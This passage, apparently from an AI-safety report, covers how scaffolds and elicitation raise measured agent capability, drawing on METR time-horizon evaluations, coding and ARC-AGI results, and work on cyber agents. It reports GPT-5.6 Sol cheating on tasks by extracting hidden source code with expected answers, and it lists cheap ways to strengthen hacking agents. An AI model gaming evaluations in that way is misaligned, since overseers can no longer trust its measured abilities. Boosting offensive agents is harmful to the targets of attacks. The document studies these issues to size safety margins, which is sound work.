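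Such a series might also show whether the gains level off. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an unchanged model must eventually stop improving, but that people can postpone this by rewriting the scaffold. An agent revising its work with the same tools soon runs out of useful changes, while new tools and tests, or a new way of dividing up the task, give it more to try. If that is right, a few months of flat scores would not be a safe reason to shrink a buffer. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but doesn't run it.

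## METR's experiment on agents built from GPT-4

In March 2024, METR ran an experiment to help evaluators choose a safety margin. It tested the same version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in June 2023, in four scaffolds that roughly retraced a year of METR's own work on agents. The most elaborate scaffold raised the model's score from 30% to 38%, a gain that METR couldn't distinguish from chance.

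The experiment tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old models, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to the gains current models would show. The design is still useful because it separates what a developer adds before release from what other people can add afterwards.

### The agents and their tasks

METR's basic scaffold gave the model a short prompt and two tools, a command line and Python. The next version used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls. METR then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the final version, the agent generated eight possible actions at every step and carried out the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained that model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

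To measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training, METR kept the basic scaffold and changed the model. It compared the raw GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, with the versions released in March and June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it from a different raw model, so a difference in scores might not have come from post-training alone.

The agents attempted 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks while building its agents. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total weight, and coding and computer systems 36%. Cybersecurity made up only 2%, from two exercises their publisher rated "Very Easy". The experiment therefore measured general competence as an agent much more than any dangerous ability.

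| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | All tools, best of eight actions | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's work on scaffolds added 8 points. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model, so a tester who used a popular agent could easily have underestimated GPT-4.

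### How large a margin the results support

METR concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, dramatically increasing the model's abilities is probably not easy. It still expected substantial room for improvement, and it did not recommend a size for the safety margin. In its overview of the work, METR describes any prediction from these results as very approximate.

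A gain from scaffolding can matter for a buffer even if it isn't statistically significant. If the errors in the two GPT-4 scores were independent, the gain would be 8 points, give or take about 8.5, so it could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16. The true range is probably narrower, because both agents attempted the same tasks. The bottom of the range matters for deciding whether the scaffold helped, but a developer choosing a buffer should worry about the top.

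The 25-point gain from post-training matters when a developer tests a model before finishing its training, or publishes the parameters of a raw model. Outsiders could then achieve much of that gain themselves. METR concluded that evaluators should train a model in basic agent skills before testing it, which leaves less for the margin to cover.

Both figures may be inaccurate. METR had spent only a day or two finding prompts for the raw model, so the measured gain from post-training was probably too large. It also chose tasks on which it expected its agents to make some progress, which could exaggerate the differences between them. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. OpenAI may also have done less to train the model for dangerous tasks, which would leave more easy improvements to be made on those tasks.

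METR couldn't test agents such as LATS and Reflexion, which submit several answers and learn from the feedback on each one, because its tasks allowed no such feedback. This omission is particularly relevant to attacks, since real attackers often get that feedback.

### Separating fixable failures from real ones

Alongside the experiment, METR published guidelines to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the testers having to do all of that work. According to METR, the estimate depends on why the model fails.

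Spurious failures have little to do with a model's underlying ability, and a small change to its training or scaffold would fix them on almost any task. In the login-page example, the agent might write the correct code and then ask the user to install it, although the agent could have done so itself. A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the agent may misunderstand how the login system checks passwords. METR also allows for tradeoffs, where a fix for one task could cause problems on others. An agent that checks every line of code may run out of budget on the login page, but telling it to check less could make it careless on other tasks.

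The tester works with two sets of tasks, a development set and a test set. On the development set, the tester can improve the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning as much as time allows. The tester continues until all the spurious failures are gone and either every major kind of remaining failure has been dealt with, or the five most important have been and new ones keep appearing. The tester then runs the model on the test set for the first time to get the score.

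The tester can still correct spurious failures on the test set by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, helping the agent past the obstacle, or counting the run as a success, but real failures must count as failures. Otherwise, the tester could keep adjusting the scaffold until it suited those particular tasks, and the score would no longer measure how well the model handles new ones. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning sign of this kind of overfitting.

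This procedure should catch many improvements that take little work before release, but the safety margin has to cover failures that are harder to fix. METR counts a failure as real if it could only be fixed with a scaffold that would take a lot of labour to design or build. One of its examples is an agent that can't fit everything it has learned on a long task into the text the model can take in. Better memory software could solve this a year later without any change to the model.

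At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that any margin they used is large enough. METR suggests checking this afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and comparing the projection with what the model can eventually do. These checks would provide the record of past accuracy that the EU Code mentions. But METR had not yet run a complete evaluation under the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

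### Working through a score

The margin enters at the end of an example protocol that METR (2024) designed for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1–4 minutes, and each level's tasks take about four times as long as those below, up to 64–256 hours at level 6. The tester averages the model's success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. A formula then turns L into a time horizon in hours:

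H = 4^L ÷ 60.

Suppose a model succeeds in 100% of runs at level 0, 90% at level 1, 60% at level 2, 40% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, and never succeeds above that. In another 10% of the level 2 runs, it stopped early and suggested that someone else finish the job. These are spurious failures, so the tester counts them as successes and raises the level 2 score to 70%:

L = 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.1

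H = 4^3.1 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.2 hours.

Under the protocol, the developer next adjusts this figure for further training, later elicitation and any other factors relevant to the threat, then compares the result with its danger threshold. METR doesn't specify the size of the adjustment or a formula for it. A simple approach is to assume that a later scaffold adds the 8 points from the GPT-4 experiment at each of levels 1 to 4. This raises L to 3.42 and the horizon to about 1.9 hours, so the model passes if the developer's danger threshold is 2 hours.

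Now take 16 points, near the top of the range. Level 1 can rise by only 10 points before it reaches 100%, so

L = 3.1 + 0.10 + 3 × 0.16 = 3.68

and the horizon is about 2.7 hours. The model fails. The same experiment can support either decision, depending on how cautious the developer is, and this is before allowing for the fact that the tasks and models were different.

Under the formula, adding 0.32 to L always multiplies the horizon by about 1.6, so the same improvement raises a model's horizon from 1.2 hours to 1.9, or from 10 hours to almost 16. A buffer fixed at 45 minutes would be large enough for the weaker model and far too small for the stronger one. Setting the buffer as a fixed multiple of the horizon would work better, if scaffolds add the same amount to L at each level.

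METR measured the average success rate, whereas Anthropic's 2023 test gave credit for one success in ten tries. METR thought a single success depended too much on luck. Its tasks were also mostly routine steps that an agent would have to chain together, and an agent that completes each step 10% of the time will almost never finish the chain. METR accepted that an attack that only needs to work once would need a different approach, such as giving the agent ten times the budget.

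METR offered only one firm number, a measured time horizon of one hour. It thought that deploying a model below that horizon, or even increasing effective compute a further fourfold, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models passed one hour long ago, and METR did not feel able to defend any higher threshold.

If a developer's team works for a month and can't elicit much more from a model, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort, though later progress with agents could change that.

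### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR's later evaluations still measure a time horizon but calculate it differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to have a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert would take.

People often asked whether METR underestimated this horizon by using its own general scaffolds instead of commercial coding agents. In February 2026, METR (2026) published a comparison of the two, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR ran Opus in the simple ReAct loop and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

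Neither commercial agent clearly helped. METR estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

METR checked whether a small token budget had limited Claude Code's performance. It raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the estimated horizon barely changed. METR also read the records of runs in which a commercial agent did much worse than expected, and corrected some scores where the scoring software had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces.

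Some of the remaining problems looked easy to fix. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user. Opus in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a bad plan until the last step and then submitted the result anyway. METR thought a few changes, such as prompts telling the agents not to give up early, might improve performance moderately. Its test therefore shows how the products performed with only minor modifications. Someone planning a long attack could adapt them much further.

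### What the later evaluations assume

METR now relies partly on developers to tell it about better elicitation. During its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to complete, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, OpenAI stated that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true without verifying it. Such an assurance can reveal a scaffold the developer already uses, but it can't cover scaffolds that haven't been built yet.

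METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The Codex scaffold did much worse, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour, although the tasks were not exactly the same. METR thought another scaffold might do better than its own but was unlikely to change its conclusions.

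METR projected future horizons instead of adding a fixed margin. It estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown, and moved the starting point back 60 days in case the company had been using a similar model internally. It then took a value near the top of the range of projections, which gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own while people tried to shut it down.

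The fivefold allowance is much larger than the GPT-4 experiment would suggest, but it also had to cover measurement error and six months of new models. METR did not separately estimate what better scaffolds would add to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the projection was high enough for OpenAI's next models, it probably covered most scaffolding gains on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max too. The projection depended on there being no sudden breakthrough, and it applied for only six months.

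The next evaluation could not show whether the projection was right. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. The treatment of cheating alone can change the measurement more than twentyfold, so a fivefold buffer is not much use in such cases.

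METR instead concluded from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also suspected that the prompts in a scaffold affect how often a model cheats, so changing the scaffold could alter the measured horizon without making the model more capable.

In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, about half the time its 2024 protocol had allowed. It used five tasks and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic now. METR did not aim to check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policy, so the result can't replace a safety buffer below such a threshold.

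### Less dependent models or similar scaffolds

METR's comparison fits the earlier signs from SWE-bench that newer models depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their coding agents for their own models, with elaborate prompts and instructions to keep to-do lists. These agents still did not clearly outperform ReAct and Triframe, which METR had not tuned to any company's models.

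But some of the scaffolds were much alike. Codex runs a loop similar to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, though it can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. A small difference between two similar loops doesn't show how much a new kind of scaffold would add. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The commercial agents were therefore compared with what was probably the better of METR's two scaffolds for each model, which would make any measured gain smaller.

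Other results suggest that scaffolds still matter. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon almost three times as long in METR's scaffold as in Codex, though the comparison was imperfect. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than with a bare command line, which is a weaker baseline than Triframe. In METR's tests from both periods, a poorly suited scaffold could lower a score considerably, but a more elaborate scaffold added little to a decent one. This supports a smaller buffer for models that developers have tested in several good scaffolds, at least for covering gains from other scaffolds available at the time.

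Future comparisons may also miss gains because the tests are too easy. In early 2026, METR (2026) called its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of them, so a better scaffold can't raise their scores much. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should leave more room for improvements to show.

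A better experiment would run the same old and new scaffolds on both an old model and a new one. If the new scaffold added 20 points to the old model and 3 to the new one, that would be good evidence that newer models require less scaffolding. If it added 3 points to both, the scaffolds might be too similar. But outside testers can't always retest old models. When METR (2026) updated its measurements in January 2026, it repeated only 14 of the 33 measurements, partly because some models were no longer publicly available and others would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

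## New scaffolds for released models on coding and puzzle benchmarks

A researcher sizing a safety buffer has to keep the model fixed and change only its scaffold. Public coding and puzzle tests now offer many such comparisons, with very different results. Recent models do about as well on coding tests with a hundred-line scaffold as with an elaborate one. But on puzzle tests, outsiders have raised a released model's score by 20 points or more, sometimes within weeks of release.

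### Why most leaderboards can't answer the question

Entries on an ordinary leaderboard differ in both model and scaffold. According to SWE-bench's leaderboard page, the full ranking for SWE-bench Verified includes scaffolds ranging from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. Each team also picks its own model. If the top score rises by 15 points in a year, the ranking doesn't show how much of that gain an older model would have made with the newer scaffold.

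SWE-bench has a ranking that runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare. Setting a safety buffer requires testing one model in many scaffolds, to estimate how much scaffolding can improve it.

### Five agents built on GPT-4o

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the best open-source coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. All five used OpenAI's GPT-4o but had different prompts, tools and procedures. The best agent solved 147 problems, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184 problems, of which only 52 were solved by all five.

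A developer that tested GPT-4o with the weakest agent would have recorded a score of 34%, compared with 49% with the best. A 20-point buffer would cover that 15-point gap, but not the 27-point gap between 34% and the 61% of problems that at least one agent solved. Hao and colleagues treat the 37 problems that the best agent missed but another agent solved as evidence of ability that a better scaffold could bring out.

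Some of those 37 may just be luck, because a model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next in the same scaffold. Suppose GPT-4o always solved 60 of the problems, solved another 120 half the time, and never solved the rest. Now run a single scaffold five times:

solved in each run: 60 + 120 × 0.5 = 120

solved at least once: 60 + 120 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 176

solved every time: 60 + 120 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 64.

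These figures are close to the real 184 and 52, even though the scaffold never changed. Separating the two effects would require running each agent five times and checking whether five different agents solve more tasks than five runs of the same agent do.

Luck probably doesn't explain the best agent's lead, since a single run in this example would almost never reach 147. That agent may have had a better design or made more attempts at each problem before submitting an answer. Luck still matters somewhat for a buffer, because an attacker who can tell which attempt worked benefits from all five.

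### Scaffolds written by other models

People designed those five agents by hand. ReCreate has a second, stronger model design the agent instead. In the main experiment, GPT-5 mini did the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 improved its scaffold, using about 20 practice tasks in each field.

1. GPT-5 mini attempts a small batch of tasks.
2. Opus reads the records of each attempt, inspects the files and test results, and looks for the reason it succeeded or failed.
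3. For each task, it proposes a change to the prompt, the procedure, the tools or the memory.
4. It merges the proposals into one new scaffold and drops those that would help with only a single task.

Some fixes were very simple. Coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submitted answer empty, and adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%. METR would call these empty submissions spurious failures, and a careful tester should find them before release.

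Hao and colleagues then tested the finished scaffolds on new tasks, without changing GPT-5 mini itself.

| Tasks | Best of three hand-designed scaffolds | ReCreate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Django, a web framework | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| Repairs to SymPy, a maths package | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| Data problems in NumPy | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| Preparing messy data | 42.8% | 51.9% |
| Algebra | 85.5% | 92.7% |
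| Harder tasks in everyday apps | 36.2% | 40.3% |

Across all thirteen sets of tasks, the average rose by about 6 points. The gains on software repairs were tiny, and the one on SymPy seems to be a single extra problem out of 55. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came in a field where the hand-designed scaffolds contained less specialist knowledge.

The result depended heavily on which model rewrote the scaffold. Scaffolds rewritten by GPT-5 mini failed to beat the hand-designed ones in most fields. This limits what a developer can learn from testing a model before release. The developer can use its best current model to improve the scaffold, but not the better model that somebody will release next year, which could then write scaffolds for the old one.

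Searching for a scaffold is also cheap. Hao and colleagues report that an earlier method, ADAS, cost about $500 to produce one agent for a puzzle test, and that ReCreate cost 36–82% less than ADAS in their own comparison. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) cuts the cost by reusing the records of earlier attempts, so that each rewrite needs no extra testing.

Other automatic methods have had mixed results. Lin and colleagues' process, which started from a bare command line, reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Harness Engineering*. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own scaffold while it works on a problem (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). In Hao and colleagues' tests it averaged 60.6%, barely above the best hand-designed scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* warns that an automatic search may fit a scaffold to the quirks of one test and its grading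 software, and that the gain would then disappear on real work.

A developer could run such a search itself. *AgentSWE* (2026) mentions AIE-Bench, which gives one agent a limited number of trials to improve another agent's scaffold. If a developer ran this test on a new model with progressively higher trial limits, it could see how much the extra trials helped and whether the gains were shrinking by the end.

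### Smaller gains on recent coding models

mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold in SWE-bench's ranking, has about 100 lines of code. The project's own page, *mini-swe-agent*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. *Harness Engineering* reports that the scaffold's results are in the same range as those of systems around a thousand times larger, but cautions that the figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates. The 74% result therefore suggests that scaffolds have diminishing returns, but does not prove it.

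Better evidence comes from studies that put the same models in several scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding requests, first in mini-SWE-agent and then in three fuller scaffolds. The fuller scaffold clearly helped in none of the twelve comparisons and clearly hurt in five. When both scaffolds failed on a chain, they first failed at the same request about half the time, which suggests that many of the failures came from the model.

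*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared seven models in three scaffolds. On its larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were within 2 points of each other on average. On the 45 hardest tasks, where a scaffold might be expected to matter most, again no scaffold led across the models, but a difference of several points could easily go undetected with so few tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The last figure is easier to judge in points. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation between scaffolds was at most

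√(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 points. The same sum for the models gives about 8 points.

The scaffold had a much larger effect on token use. One of the models, Kimi K3, needed 2.6 million tokens for each task it solved in mini-SWE-agent, and 1.3 million in another scaffold called Pi. A test that reports only success rates at a generous token budget would not show this difference. Someone with a fixed token budget could make twice as many attempts with Pi, which is a gain in ability wherever attempts can be checked.

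Differences between scaffolds were also modest in *ShellBench* (2026), which tested eleven models on everyday computer tasks in five scaffolds. Four of the scaffolds typically shifted a model's score by roughly 1–3 points. The fifth, Claude Code, shifted scores by almost 5 points, and it lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score to 53.2%, about 8 points below that model's average.

These results are hard to reconcile with some others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites two studies in which the choice of scaffold changed scores by 24 and 27 points.

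I think the comparisons differ mainly in the quality of their worst scaffold, a pattern METR's tests had already suggested. These studies strengthen the case for a smaller buffer when a developer has tried several decent coding scaffolds.

That smaller buffer might not cover new scaffolding ideas, since most of these studies, like the earlier ones, compare scaffolds from the same period. SWE-bench Verified is also a weak test of new scaffolds, because answers may have leaked into training data and the best score with a minimal scaffold is 97%, which leaves only 3 points to gain.

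### Outsiders' systems on ARC-AGI-2

Puzzle tests leave more room for improvement. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, checks leading entries on unpublished puzzles.

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) verified a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The system repeatedly generates an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. It raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

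*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a three-stage system that reached 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. Land built it alone, with help from AI coding tools.

1. Three released models produce up to 29 answers. Some work from the grid as text, some from a slightly distorted picture of it, and some by writing a program.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the answers together with the reasoning behind them, and choose the two most likely to be right.
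3. The system adds up the judges' choices and submits the top two.

Land reports a gain of 18.7 points over GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2%. But his system used the ordinary GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% on its own at $1.90 per puzzle, so the system's gain over its strongest component was 20 points. The other two models he used, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 37.6% and 31% on their own.

Because the system mixes models from three companies, it isn't a clean test of any one of them. But it does show that a developer could easily overlook combinations with other companies' models. OpenAI might test GPT-5.2 thoroughly in every scaffold it has and still not try it together with Google's and Anthropic's models, although anyone who buys access to all three can.

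Spending more money doesn't fully explain these gains. GPT-5.2 Pro cost about eight times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher. Google's expensive mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle, so Poetiq's system scored 9 points higher for less than half the price. If Google had treated Deep Think's score as the highest its models could reach, Poetiq's result would have disproved that estimate within weeks.

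Land's score also depended on how the system chose among its answers. On the public puzzles, at least one of the 29 answers was correct in 86% of cases, but the system submitted a correct answer in only 77%. His judges chose a correct answer in seven more of the 167 cases than a simple majority vote would have. A better selection method could still raise the score by several points without any change to the models.

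The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq later reached 75% by putting GPT-5.2 into its existing system, with no special training or adjustment for the model. Poetiq measured this score itself, and it is not an official result. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC-AGI and might not work on real tasks. The method at least carries over between models, since Poetiq also reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5.

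### From 13% to 85% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The official ranking uses a deliberately plain scaffold. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize says it keeps scaffolds designed for the games in a separate community ranking, and warns readers not to take those scores as progress towards general intelligence.

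For one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, there are now three results on the same 25 public games.

| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's plain scaffold | 13.3% |
| The same games with two of OpenAI's settings turned on | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's NOOA | 85.1% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the first gain. The plain scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, as it does in its own products. The score almost tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

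In NVIDIA's scaffold, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent writes a small program that predicts what each action will do in the game. After every turn, it compares the prediction with what happened and corrects any errors in the program. Once it judges the program reliable, it can use it to search for a good plan without taking any actions in the game. This raised the score by almost 72 points over the plain scaffold, at a total cost of $332.

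OpenAI published its 38.3% result on 29 July 2026, nearly three weeks after NVIDIA's. A developer that relied on its own product settings to measure this ability would have measured a score 47 points below what outsiders had already achieved. The buffers in this report's examples are all much smaller than this gap.

The 85.1% score warrants some caution because it comes from public games that the builders could study. A scaffold can also contain the answers. ARC Prize once listed one with as much human intelligence built into it as possible, and its 95.3% score reflects its builders' abilities more than any model's. But *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) uses a method similar to NVIDIA's, with no code or prompts written for particular games. Rodionov also checked for ways the agent could find hidden information and closed those he found in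 earlier versions. His later entry in the community ranking scored 99.0%, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on knowing the games in advance.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its unpublished games in two scaffolds on the same day. It published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

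| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People usually quote the best score in each column, which gives a gap of 37 points. When reasoning effort is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the second figure came from the Standard harness.

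This gap shows how much a tester can miss by using a plain scaffold, even with a very capable new model. An outside evaluator or a regulator without access to OpenAI's features would be most at risk of this mistake. The gap can't be turned into a rate of improvement, since no time passed between the two tests. It also isn't really a gain after release, because OpenAI already had both features and would presumably use them in its own tests.

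Astra's results also complicate the idea that better models depend less on their scaffolds. Astra scored far higher than earlier models in the Standard harness, but still gained a great deal from better memory. In a third scaffold, which let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers, planners and game models. A model that can write its own tools needs less outside help with them, but it can't fix a scaffold that deletes its reasoning.

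ARC Prize expects the best general ideas to end up inside the models or the companies' own services. It cites step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. This should reduce what outsiders can add to new models. But it doesn't protect an older model that is still available, because people can use the new idea with that model too.

### How quickly the gains arrive

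ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 50.2% on the public games in March 2026, 63.1% in May, 78.4% on 1 July and 99.0% two weeks later. This rise is not a reliable basis for a buffer, because most of the scores are self-reported and the entries use different models. NVIDIA's scaffold scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so changing the model alone could account for a 35-point rise. Some new scaffolds also helped little, including one that ARC Prize adapted itself, which scored only 5.2% in May.

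The delay between a model's release and a new scaffold can be short. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Land submitted his system on December 15. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had come out in November. He could move this fast because he had spent the autumn developing the method on older models and only had to swap in the new ones. NVIDIA's result for GPT-5.6 Sol came in early July, a few weeks after METR's evaluation of that model.

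These gains are less steady than the 3 or 5 points a month in the earlier examples. An existing scaffold can add 20 points to a new model almost at once, and then little may change until someone has another idea. A rate calculated from the first few weeks would be far too high, and one averaged over a quiet year could be far too low. For a hosted model, it is more useful to try the best public scaffolds before release, including those built for competitors' models.

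Land expects the advantage of any fixed system like his to shrink as single models improve, and says newer models had already narrowed the gap at much lower cost. But this compares his system with newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 itself stopped benefiting from new scaffolds.

### What might carry over to dangerous tasks

Whether these gains apply to dangerous abilities depends on why the scaffolds worked. ARC Prize says this kind of repeated checking and revision requires a model that knows enough about the subject and a task that provides feedback on whether an answer is good. Software repairs, games and many cyberattacks meet both conditions.

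Scaffolds that search through thousands of attempts should help far less with biological weapons than with coding and puzzles. A person following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait days or weeks to learn whether a step succeeded, and each failure uses up materials and time. Better memory and access to scientific tools could still help with planning, and a tester who asks the model only short questions could miss those gains.

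The general improvements seem more likely to carry over than the specialised ones. Keeping a model's reasoning between actions should help with any long task, including an attack that takes hundreds of steps. A method for drawing coloured grids probably helps only with grid puzzles. The program that predicts each move is somewhere in between. It works well in games with fixed rules, but may work less well against a defended computer network, where people can change things.

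Coding may also be a poor guide to dangerous tasks because so many people have worked on it. Companies train their models heavily for software work in simple scaffolds, which may be why outsiders can add so little. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, was new, outsiders found enormous gains within months. Dangerous tasks may be more like these games, since developers train models less for them and few people publish scaffolds for them. For a dangerous task that nobody has worked on much, I think the puzzle results are the safer guide to the buffer's size, even though they come from games.

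## How far cyber agents improve on a small budget

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's success rate on hacking exercises from 58% to at least 81% with less than $36 of computing. The best method did not change the model's parameters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has since found large gains from better scaffolds and from letting a model work longer on each task. Some of these gains are bigger than the 20-point buffer in the earlier examples, but a developer could find many of them before release.

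### What a fixed audit misses

Developers usually test a model's hacking ability with one agent and a set number of attempts. Wei and colleagues argue that developers learn too little this way about what an attacker could do, because an attacker can keep improving the agent. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because it gives clear feedback, and a successful attack can pay for a lot of computing.

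In earlier tests, OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts at each exercise, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. The British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 also varied the number of steps in each attempt. None of these testers let the agent rewrite its prompts, redesign its scaffold or train on its own successes.

The researchers gave their agent no help from experts or stronger models, so that any improvement came from the model itself. This makes their attacker weaker than many real ones. ReCreate, for instance, used a stronger model to write the scaffold.

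The researchers also separated targets that an attacker can reset from targets that an attacker can't. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and the attacker can't undo that. For targets that can't be reset, the researchers counted only one attempt.

### Five changes to one agent

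The experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, in an existing scaffold for hacking exercises. The exercises came from InterCode CTF, a set based on a competition for high school students. After removing ten faulty exercises, the researchers used 54 for practice and 36 for testing. They set a budget of eight GPU-hours, equivalent to running one H100 (a widely used AI chip) for eight hours.

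| Change | What the attacker does | What the budget allowed | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts the exercise again after a failure | 33 attempts of 20 steps | No |
| Longer attempts | Allows more steps before stopping | 5 attempts of 50 steps | No |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite the instructions after each failure | 15 attempts | No |
| Scaffold refinement | Has the model redesign its own scaffold on the practice set | Up to 3 attempts afterwards | No |
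| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts | Up to 3 attempts afterwards | Yes |

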